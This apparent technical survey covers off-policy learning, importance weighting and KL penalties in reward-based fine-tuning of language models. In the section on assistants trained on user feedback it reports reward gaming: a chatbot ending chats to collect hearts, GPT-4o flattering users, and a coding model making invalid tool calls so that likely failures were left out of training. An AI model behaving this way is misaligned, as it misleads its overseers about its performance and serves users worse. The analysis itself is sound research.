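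Logs from real customers were harder to use. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 69,412 translated eBay product titles that customers had rated from one to five stars. Learning from the ratings with reweighted matching gave 28.19 BLEU, the same as learning from randomized ratings and slightly below the starting model's 28.38. The customers' ratings had almost no correlation with those of bilingual experts (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with each other.

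Adding a reward model raised the predicted user rating from 53.93 to 55.42 without improving the translations. BLEU stayed about the same, and the number of edits needed per hundred reference words rose from 58 to 64. The reward model overrated translations with serious errors, and training then favored those translations.

Imitation worked much better. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained on all the logged translations as if they were human references and ignored the ratings, BLEU rose to 34.47. Keeping only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random subset of the same size gave 34.16. The starting model had never been trained on product titles, and the gain came from training on some. A policy can therefore improve by moving toward a logging policy without learning from the rewards.

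Clicks were more informative than star ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues used Spanish searches that led a customer to click on a translated title, and rewarded the words in a translation that matched the search. This raised the share of search words appearing in the titles from 46 to 68 percent, compared with 63 percent for imitation. BLEU reached 34.52. The method needed no propensities, because a search query can be used to score any translation, including ones not in the log.

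### Importance weights for whole texts

None of the successful systems so far depended on dividing by a small propensity. A language model that samples its text would need exactly that. Such a model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, and so is its importance weight:

w(y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where π₀ is the logging policy. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more likely, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. If it makes each 10 percent less likely, the weight is 0.9^100, or about 1/38,000. One text of the first kind counts for as much as 500 million of the second.

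Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the variance of these weights for the case where the ratios at different positions are independent:

Var(w) = ∏ₜ (1 + χ²ₜ) − 1.

Here χ²ₜ is the chi-squared divergence at token t, the average of the squared ratio, minus one. Ratios that typically differ from 1 by 10 percent have a divergence of about 0.01. The variance is then 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the weights for long agent transcripts can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the average.

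Truncation doesn't fix the estimate. Suppose the logging policy writes a 48-token text at one nat per token, or a probability of about 37 percent for each token. The whole text then has a probability of e^−48, or about 10^−21. With τ = 0.1, its reward is multiplied by π(y|x)/0.1, which is about 10^−20 for a new policy with similar variety. Even if the new policy made the text a million times more likely, the weight would be about 10^−14. Every weighted reward is close to zero, so the estimated risk is almost exactly 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the true risk is at most about 1 plus a margin, which is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 1.

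The bound again favors copying, because only policies that put a sizable probability on the exact texts in the log receive credit. Lowering τ to e^−48 would restore the weights, but the data requirement grows with 1/τ², so a useful margin would require more than 10^41 log entries.

### The sample size grows exponentially with KL

The truncated bound is only one method, and a better one might need less data. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, find how much data importance weighting itself requires. To estimate an average under π from samples of π₀, the required number is roughly

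n ≈ exp( KL(π‖π₀) ).

Texts typical of π have log ratios, log(π/π₀), near the average under π, which is the KL. They are therefore about exp(KL) times rarer under π₀ than under π, so a log of far fewer than exp(KL) texts sampled from π₀ probably contains none of them.

The precise statement has two halves. Let L be the KL divergence, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. With n = e^(L+t) samples, the average error of the estimate is at most

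e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( ln w > L + t/2 ),

where the probability P refers to texts drawn from π. With only n = e^(L−t) samples, the estimate can fail even for a reward that is always 1. It should then equal 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P( ln w ≤ L − t/2 ) / (1 − δ).

If ln w usually stays close to L, both P terms are small, and e^L marks the boundary between success and failure.

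One published summarization policy drifted roughly 14 nats from its reference model. At that distance, an estimate needs about e^14, or 1.2 million, samples per prompt. If every reward were 1, an estimate from 8,100 samples (e^9) would reach 0.5 at most about 8 percent of the time, provided ln w rarely falls below 11.5. A developer who needs only the average across prompts can pool them, and about 1.2 million entries in total might then be enough. Searching the same log for the best policy takes more entries than evaluating one fixed policy.

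Chatterjee and Diaconis prove essentially the same threshold for the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, as in the first repair for translation. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a version of their theorem for estimating the frequency of a rare kind of response. In that version, L is the KL divergence from π₀ of π restricted to those responses. So the overall KL doesn't indicate how much data it takes to measure a rare failure.

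Reward fine-tuning needs no importance weights to score new responses, but the tuned policy's distance from the reference model still affects how well the comparisons cover those responses. Suppose the reference model had written all the compared responses, four per prompt. At a KL divergence of 14 nats, the tuned policy's typical responses are ones the reference would produce about once in a million tries, so labelers would almost certainly have seen none like them for that prompt. The scores of such responses then depend on how well the reward model generalizes from other prompts, which the KL doesn't measure.

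### Smaller weights, and what they cost

Developers routinely train language models on slightly outdated samples, which the exponential argument may seem to rule out. They manage this by keeping the samples recent and using something other than the full weight. The table compares the options for a 100-token text in which every ratio is 1.1.

| Weight | Value at token 50 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
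| Product over the whole text | 13,800 | Enormous variance |
| Product over the tokens so far | 117 | Variance still grows along the text |
| Ratio of the current token | 1.1 | Ignores how likely the preceding text was |
| Geometric mean over the text | 1.1 | Ignores length |
| No weight | 1 | Ignores the mismatch entirely |

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, weights each token by its own ratio. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the probability of having reached that point in the text. *VESPO* (2026) describes token weights as a first-order approximation and notes that the geometric mean treats texts of different lengths alike. If every token has a ratio of 1.1, a 10-token text should have a weight of about 2.6 and a 100-token text about 13,800, but the geometric mean gives both a weight of 1.1. The eBay experiments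 normalized translation probabilities by length in a similar way years earlier. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) derives the bias from using no weight at all, which is zero when the samples come from the current policy and grows as they become stale.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the product of the probability ratios for the tokens so far. It gives an unbiased gradient when the value assigned to each token depends only on the text up to that token, and it leaves out the noise from later tokens. The product still gets large, so they clip it, which reintroduces some bias. Because the spread of its logarithm grows with the square root of the position, they widen the clipping limits at the same rate. On mathematics problems, this method scored higher on average than GRPO and a method that uses the geometric mean. All of these schemes are designed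 to correct for a rollout policy a few updates old, not for a gap of 14 nats.

Choosing among fewer actions also keeps the weights small. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and learns which prompt to give it for each user, so the log needs propensities for prompts, not for sentences. With many prompts even those weights become large, so the method also shares rewards between similar sentences. It divides each reward by the logging policy's probability of producing any sentence similar to the logged one, which is far higher than the probability of that exact sentence. In a benchmark with personalized movie descriptions, this increased performance fivefold. The method relies on similar sentences earning similar rewards, which is plausible for movie descriptions but fails where a single word, such as "not", reverses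 the meaning.

### Assistants trained on user feedback

Companies with popular chatbots have far larger logs than eBay had, but those logs often lack the propensities. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) lists an unknown logging policy among the main obstacles to learning from recorded conversations. Recent accounts from three companies describe other ways to use feedback from such logs.

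In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the heart reactions that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a response. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million logged responses to predict hearts, using an ordinary classification loss with no term for propensities. They then optimized a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 against this prediction together with helpfulness and safety scores, using a KL penalty to keep the model near its own starting point.

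For ten earlier models not optimized for hearts, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Optimization made the prediction less trustworthy. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7 percent and a larger weight by 28 percent. But with the larger weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent and the model began ending conversations for no reason. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so a logged message with "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one.

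OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. During training the model wrote new responses and the reward signals rated them, so OpenAI must have used past ratings to predict whether users would approve of responses they had never seen. The account doesn't mention propensities or importance weights.

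Propensities would not have prevented this failure, because users can approve of a response that is bad for them. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model in a live test and seemed to like it. That test measured reactions to the new model directly, which is better evidence about approval than any reweighted log. A valid bound on average approval could also have supported the update. OpenAI said in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

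The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, trains on data so recent that it hardly needs importance weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting users' reactions to the current version of their coding model, Composer, updating the model, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. They had first used this approach on another model, Tab. They don't mention propensities either, but the model in training is almost the same as the one that generated the data, so the importance ratios stay near 1. In a live test, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

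Composer exploited its reward even though it trained on fresh data. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. It also learned to keep failures out of the log. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The fix was to keep the invalid calls and count them as failures. Recorded propensities would not have corrected this bias, because they can reweight only the entries that a log contains.

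## The 2020 summarization project: which models wrote the training comparisons

A penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps a policy near the reward model's training data only if the reference model wrote that data or produces similar text. Few developers publish enough detail to check this, but Stiennon and colleagues did for OpenAI's project to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Their appendix lists how many comparisons came from each pair of sources, and the two reference models wrote very little of the data.

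### The penalty's ancestor in learning from chat logs

Stiennon and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work on recorded conversations. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put over 40 dialog models on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges between the models and visitors. Most of the reward came from people replying with positive sentiment, at length, or with laughter, which the researchers measured by counting each "ha". They then trained a new model on these records without any new conversations.

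Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favors the word with the highest estimate. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, but the data contained only a few of them at any given point, so the highest estimate was often just the largest overestimate. To steer the learner toward choices that are "realistic, and likely to be in the batch", they penalized KL divergence from a prior, a dialog model pretrained on existing conversations.

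A prior can make choices realistic whoever produced the batch. It makes them likely to be in the batch only if it resembles the models that did, and those were over 40 models with different architectures and training data. Jaques and colleagues also tried an averaged prior:

p_MA(a|s) = Σ_M S(M) p(a|s; M).

Here p(a|s; M) is the probability that model M gives to word a after text s, and the S(M) are weights. One weighting they suggest is the share of the batch that each model generated, which brings the prior close to μ, the mixture of sources. The match isn't exact because in a true mixture over whole replies, the weights would shift with each word toward the models most likely to have written the text so far.

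People who chatted with the resulting systems rated them on five qualities, each on a 7-point scale. The ratings totaled 14.4 with the averaged prior, 14.7 with the single prior, and between 10.6 and 11.9 for methods without a penalty. The margins of error were about 2 points, so the difference between the two priors is too small to show that either is better. The penalty clearly helped, apparently because it kept the language realistic. Without it, the learner asked a question and used the maximum of 30 tokens in every turn.

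### Who wrote the summaries

Each Reddit post in the summarization project came with a short summary by the person who wrote the post, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". OpenAI fine-tuned several generations of models on these summaries. The two reference models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, came from the last generation.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing distance from the reference. The first is that the penalty encourages variety, a reason that doesn't depend on where the comparisons came from. The second is that it keeps the policy away from "outputs that are too different from those that the reward model has seen". This second reason applies the earlier argument about the batch to a reward model, and it assumes that the reference's summaries resemble the ones labelers compared.

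The rows of the source table add up to 64,709 comparisons, or 129,418 summaries, for the final reward models. The stated size of the dataset is 64,832 in the paper.

| Who wrote the summaries | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier supervised models | 59,885 | 46.3% |
| Authors of the Reddit posts | 28,242 | 21.8% |
| Earlier policies from reinforcement learning | 23,345 | 18.0% |
| Best-of-n sampling from supervised models | 13,464 | 10.4% |
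| The 1.3B reference | 3,832 | 3.0% |
| The 6.7B reference | 650 | 0.5% |

A supervised model two generations older than the reference models wrote 30 percent of the summaries, more than any other source. Outputs from old models accumulated because the team trained each new reward model on every label collected so far. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for choosing sources and went with "what seemed best at the time".

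The references' shares also became small only late in the project. The same appendix gives the training data of the earlier reward models and the starting point of each policy, which together show how much of a reward model's data the reference had written at each stage.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Reference for the policies trained against it | Final KL from the reference, in nats | Reference's share of the summaries |
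|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | Third-generation supervised model | 1.8 | 0 |
| Third | 47,145 | 1.3B reference | 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 | 0 |
| Final, 1.3B | 64,709 | 1.3B reference | 18.0 | 3.0% |
| Final, 6.7B | 64,709 | 6.7B reference | 14.0 | 0.5% |

The team used the second reward model only for best-of-n sampling, and the supervised model that supplied those samples had also written none of the summaries in the training comparisons. So until the last round, the KL penalty always pulled toward a model whose summaries the reward model had not been trained on. This includes the experiments with the third reward model, which produced the paper's well-known curve of human preference against KL.

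The reward model still worked, at least for mild optimization, probably because all the supervised models had learned from the same kind of Reddit summaries. A reward model that could score one model's summaries could probably score another's. That is a reasonable assumption, but a logging policy doesn't need it, because it is close to its own log by definition.

### The data name their sources but give no propensities

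Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the project with openly available models and described the released comparisons in detail. Each entry in the training data contains the post, two summaries, the name of the policy behind each summary, some batch information and the labeler's choice. This is more than most preference datasets offer, but a policy's name does not give the propensity of its summary, and there are several obstacles to working out one from the other.

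Temperature is one of them. The labels for the reference models' samples end in "t0.7", which indicates a sampling temperature of 0.7. Sampling at this temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to one, which favors likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the second drops to about 4 percent. These differences multiply over a summary of up to 48 tokens, so propensities computed from the model's ordinary probabilities would be wrong, especially for unusual summaries.

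Best-of-n sampling distorts the probabilities further. Stiennon and colleagues drew n summaries at temperature 0.7, scored them with a reward model and kept the best. If a fraction F of a model's samples score below a given summary, best-of-n multiplies that summary's probability by roughly nF^(n−1). With n = 8, a summary of median score becomes 16 times rarer, while one near the top becomes almost 8 times more common. With n = 512, the largest n used to generate the reward models' training data, a summary of median score or below practically never appears. Yet the KL of best-of-n from its base model is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is only 5.2 nats for n = 512.

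For the fifth of the summaries that people wrote, no propensity exists to recover.

Even the references' shares depend on the version of the data. The released training set has 92,858 comparisons, according to Huang and colleagues. Of these, 5,614 are between two samples from the 6.7B reference, a pairing that does not appear in the source table for the final reward models. These comparisons bring that model's share of the summaries in the released set to 6.4 percent, nearly thirteen times its share in the data used to train OpenAI's own reward models.

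### What a small share is worth

There is a good reply to all this on behalf of the penalty: the reference does not need to have written all the data, or even most of it. Let s be the share of responses that the reference wrote, and ν the mixture of all the other sources. Then

μ(y|x) = s π_ref(y|x) + (1 − s) ν(y|x) ≥ s π_ref(y|x).

Dividing π(y|x) by both sides and taking logarithms gives

ln( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) ≤ ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + ln(1/s).

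Averaging over responses from π turns the log ratios into KL divergences:

KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln(1/s).

A policy close to the reference is thus also close to the data, with a KL divergence at most ln(1/s) nats larger. That is 3.5 nats for the 1.3B reference, whose share s is 3 percent, and 5.3 nats for the 6.7B reference, whose share is 0.5 percent. This bound holds whatever the other sources are, since they can only add probability. The reply requires that the team assigned sources to posts without regard to content, so that s is about the same for every kind of post, and that KL(π‖π_ref) is measured with the reference at the temperature that produced the data.

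The extra term is modest compared with each policy's drift from its reference. If the temperatures match, the final 6.7B policy is at most 14.0 + 5.3 = 19.3 nats from the data, and the final 1.3B policy is at most 18.0 + 3.5 = 21.5 nats from it. The first number in each sum is the drift, and the second comes from the reference's small share of the summaries. The drift is therefore a larger problem than the reference having written only 0.5 percent of the summaries.

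But nats are logarithms, and they make the cost look smaller than it is. At 14 nats, the 6.7B reference would write the tuned policy's typical summaries about once in 1.2 million tries, but the inequality guarantees only that the mixture would write them about once in 240 million. In terms of plain probability ratios, the small share costs a factor of 1/s, or about 200, and the same factor applies to the chi-squared divergence:

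1 + χ²(π‖μ) ≤ (1/s) (1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

Guarantees that depend on ratios, including those of off-policy learning, weaken by the full factor. The inequality limits only the policy's distance from the data, not the reward model's errors at that distance.

The derivation uses nothing specific to the reference, so it works for any source in the mixture. One of the earlier policies from reinforcement learning wrote 6.7 percent of the summaries, so its bound adds 2.7 nats to the final policy's distance from it. This earlier policy started from the same 1.3B reference as the final policy, used the same penalty strength, and optimized a reward model trained on about three quarters as many comparisons. If the final policy were 10 nats from it, the final policy's distance from the data would be at most 12.7 nats instead of 21.5. In that case, the final policy would be close to the data mainly because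 the team regularly sent new policies' outputs to labelers, and less because of the penalty.

When s is zero, ln(1/s) is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the distance. The human-written summaries don't provide a limit either, even though they made up 22 percent of the total (for which ln(1/s) is only 1.5 nats) and the reference learned to imitate them, because supervised training controls the wrong direction of the divergence. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to what people wrote, but hardly for giving some probability to what nobody would write. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly 90 percent of the time and produces gibberish the other 10 percent. The KL divergence of the human distribution from the model is 0.105 nats, while that of the model from the human distribution is infinite. Reinforcement learning could then make the gibberish common if the reward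 model was never trained on it and happens to score it highly.

### Where comparisons come from now

We can use open recipes to see how often s is above zero today. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, set a common pattern in which several models answer each prompt and another model rates the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adapts this pattern. Four models drawn at random from a pool respond to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates the responses on four criteria. The response with the highest average rating becomes the preferred response, and a random lower-rated one becomes the rejected response.

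The team added 19,444 pairs in which one response came from Tülu 3's SFT model, which is also the reference. The full set for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs, so s is about 3.6 percent and the extra term is 3.3 nats. OpenAI's 1.3B reference had almost the same figure in 2020 by coincidence, but the Tülu team included its reference's responses on purpose because it had found that they improved results.

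Tülu 3 learned from these pairs by direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* also describes reinforcement learning against reward models trained on UltraFeedback, which is older than Tülu 3 and so contains none of its responses (s = 0). The two reinforcement learning runs averaged 54.5 and 55.5 on the team's benchmarks, slightly below the 55.7 of the model they started from. The best direct preference optimization run reached 57.3 with the same dataset, so other models' responses can't fully explain the lower scores.

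Some later recipes set s = 0 deliberately. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) replaces Tülu 3's pool and judge with two small models. The stronger one writes every preferred response and the weaker one every rejected response, which saves about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute as Tülu 3, uses this idea for its reasoning model. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

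This is even less like a bandit log, because nobody judged the responses. One counts as better because of which model wrote it. Learning from the contrast between the two Qwen models still improved Olmo 3's SFT model, whereas imitating Qwen3 32B's responses had made it worse. But the contrast covers every difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's 7B chat model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after preference training. The rate was higher after training only on Qwen-written pairs than after training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1, in which the responses came from a pool of 23 open models. The choice of models also affects ability. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), changing the two models moved a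 small model's average over seven benchmarks by between −1.0 and +1.6 percent.

Olmo 3's later reinforcement learning stage drops the KL penalty, "as a common practice", although a language model judge provides some of its rewards. *Olmo 3* reports that this did not lead to overoptimization. Such a recipe isn't meant to keep the model near any data, so who wrote the comparisons doesn't matter for the penalty.

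In other projects, developers take the comparisons or the finished reward model from someone else, and s then depends on which reference model they use with it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied five popular preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's mix, unchanged to one model based on Llama and another based on Qwen. Tülu 3's mix contains some responses from a Llama-based model trained on Tülu's instructions but none from that model's Qwen-based counterpart, so using the same data with the Qwen-based reference instead can lower s from a few percent to zero.

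General-purpose reward models are not built for a particular reference model. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, draws on about 109,000 public comparisons covering conversation, mathematics and code. In some of the code pairs, the rejected response is a working program into which the dataset's creators had inserted a bug. No policy sampled those programs in the usual sense, so it is unclear what their propensities would be. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes another dataset still in use, which has 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. A comment is labelled as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still got a higher score from votes. Because people wrote these comments, s is zero for every language model.

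Researchers have continued to reuse OpenAI's summarization data in this way for years. Huang and colleagues used them to train reward models for references from the Pythia family, open models that had written none of the summaries, so s = 0. Their tuned 2.8B and 6.9B models still beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model, at least with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The Pythia references had learned from the same Reddit summaries as OpenAI's, so the two families probably wrote similar summaries. In 2026, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* again optimized a Pythia summarizer against an existing Pythia reward model for the same task.

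*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) took more care to stay close to the distribution of its own SFT model, keeping only comparisons in which supervised models had written both summaries. This removes the outputs of heavily optimized policies, which look least like those of an SFT model. It does not make s positive, because the remaining summaries still come from OpenAI's supervised models.

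Even with s = 0, a developer can measure the distance to the data directly if the source models are public. Apart from some filtering, half of the responses in Olmo 3's reasoning comparisons come from Qwen3 32B and half from Qwen3 0.6B, and anyone can download both models. The developer could use samples to estimate the KL divergence, with the average of the two models' probabilities as μ. The mixture inequality gives an upper limit of KL(π‖Qwen3 32B) + ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.7 nats. The penalty could also use this mixture in place of the reference, much as Jaques and colleagues used their averaged prior. The policy would then stay near the responses that shaped its reward, though half of those responses come from a model chosen for being worse.

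## Correcting a reward model as the policy moves

A penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses that the reward model has learned from. The alternative is to let the policy move and update the reward model along the way. The most direct way to do this is to have labelers judge the policy's new responses, and Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this helps.

In their offline condition, the original language model wrote all the compared texts, so the reference was about as close to a logging policy as a reference model gets. Even there, its probabilities would need adjusting to serve as propensities. For summaries, for example, the team redrew each sample until it had a line break between tokens 55 and 75, then cut it off at that break. In the online condition, labelers also judged texts from the policy being trained, and the team periodically retrained the reward model.

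Reinforcement learning ran for N = 2 million texts. Before text n, it paused unless the number of labels had reached

l(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀) (1 − (1 − n/N)²),

where L₀ is the number collected before reinforcement learning began and L is the final total. Halfway through training, this formula requires 75 percent of the additional labels. The team retrained the reward model 19 times at equal steps in the label count, so about three quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new random output layer, and went once through all the labels collected so far.

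On the style tasks, fresh labels made little or no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied at 50 percent on positive sentiment, and the online policy won 52 percent of comparisons on vivid description. On Reddit summaries with 60,000 labels, Ziegler and colleagues report a 71 percent preference for the online policy in their introduction but 64 percent in their detailed results. On news articles, the preference was 65 percent.

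The summarization result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same evaluations, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 by 40 to 60, so differences between training runs can be about as large as the benefit of online labels. The labelers also favored copied text. The online policy copied whole sentences in 71 percent of cases on Reddit and 98 percent on news, and labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. Online training raised the average word overlap with the reference summaries from 25.6 to 28.7 on news but only from 11.1 to 11.2 on Reddit.

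Online labeling was also hard to run. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and poor labelers often went unnoticed until the reward model had trained on their answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by labeling responses from the current policy, training the policy against a frozen reward model, and then labeling a batch from the new policy.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

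*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids collecting new labels by applying importance weights to the old comparisons. It treats the supervised fine-tuned model as the logging policy for the reward model's data. That is accurate in the paper's experiments, where the supervised fine-tuned model generated every compared response.

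They argue that more comparisons from the supervised model can't solve the problem. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the parameters θ° that best fit human preferences on the supervised model's responses. Other parameters, θ\*, may fit better on the responses of a later policy π, so

L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ\*),

where L_π is the reward model's average loss on pairs written by π. The policy then learns from the wrong reward model, and may miss the best policy however long it trains.

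This argument requires a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies, and the two losses would be equal. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 30 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The supervised model writes fewer than 30 words 90 percent of the time. Both summaries are short in 81 percent of its pairs and long in only 1 percent, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that writes long summaries 90 percent of the time, and the rule is wrong for the 81 percent of its pairs in which both summaries are long.

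The correction multiplies the loss on each old pair by

w = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / ( π_ref(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x) ),

where π_ref is the supervised model and y_w and y_l are the winner and loser. The probabilities of the prompt and of the labeler's choice cancel, since neither depends on which model wrote the responses. In the example, a pair of long summaries gets a weight of (0.9/0.1)² = 81, and a pair of short ones gets (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.012. Long pairs now carry 81 percent of the total weight, so the reward model learns that shorter is better without a single new label.

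Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted model's loss on the later policy's pairs exceeds the best possible loss by at most

4W·ℜ_N + W·C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) ).

N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss, and ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible the reward model is. If W stays fixed, the bound goes to zero as N grows. But with the 278,496 comparisons in the paper's experiments and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone exceeds C once W passes about 194. If a policy makes every token in two 30-token summaries 10 percent more likely, that pair's weight is 1.1^60, or about 300.

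The proof also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance. In the actual method, they depend on the data, because the later policy was trained using the first reward model, which was itself fitted to the same comparisons. The bound applies only to the reward model's loss, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best policy.

Their practical algorithm works in rounds:

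1. Sample response pairs from the supervised model, label them, and train a reward model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train the policy on k sampled responses, with a KL penalty toward the policy that began the round.
3. Compute weights for the original pairs under the new policy, and retrain the reward model with them.
4. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts expected rewards, and return to step 2.

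From the second round on, the penalty pulls toward the current policy instead of the supervised model. The reasoning is that reweighting makes the reward model more accurate near the current policy, so the next policy should stay there.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, but a retraining interval of k = 100,000 worked better in practice than shorter intervals, possibly because the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

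### Did the weights produce the improvement?

The method worked with unmodified weights in a toy problem where each action was a pair of numbers. It came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They sampled the response pairs at temperature 1, so the supervised model's ordinary probabilities were the propensities. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's own responses. The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the 6.9B model, where it is GRPO.

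| Model and task | Baseline | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others reports a single run. Results also improved, from 57.0 to 70.4 percent, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results. For the 1B model, three rounds took 653 minutes of computation instead of 549.

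However, these experiments hardly used the weights. Since a weight for a pair of whole texts can be enormous, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w with

( w / (0.9 + 0.1w) )^0.001.

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no comparison can have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.0023. A comparison with a raw weight of one in a billion still has a weight of 0.98. In the summary-length example, the weights of 81 and 0.012 would become 1.002 and 0.996, and the reward model would still prefer longer summaries. Ackermann and colleagues liken the exponent to averaging the ratio over tokens, but for a 106-token response that would require an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large as 0.001.

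About two thirds of the improvement seems to come from moving the penalty's reference. In single runs with the 1B model, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving only the reference and keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent.

The remaining 4 points may not come from the weights either. The full method also trains new reward models, and no test combined new reward models with equal weights. A new reward model can make different mistakes from the first, which might stop the policy from exploiting the first one's mistakes. Stronger weights didn't consistently help. Without the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent.

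The method also requires that the supervised model generated every compared response and that its probability for each one is available. The 2020 summarization project would not have met the first requirement, because its reference models generated only a few percent of the data. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier variant of direct preference optimization, avoids both requirements by weighting pairs using only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting is correct only if the data source generated all responses with equal probability. It still did somewhat better than the unweighted version in their summarization test with the 1B model (47.0 percent against 43.7).

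Importance weights can also help before reinforcement learning begins. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reweights the supervised training data by the ratio of the target policy to the logging policy that wrote the data, which the paper calls the "behavior policy." This improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning, but it does not correct errors in a reward model.

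### The reward model's starting point also matters

Importance weights depend on which policies generated the responses, so they can't account for the network the reward model started from. That network mattered in the experiments in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

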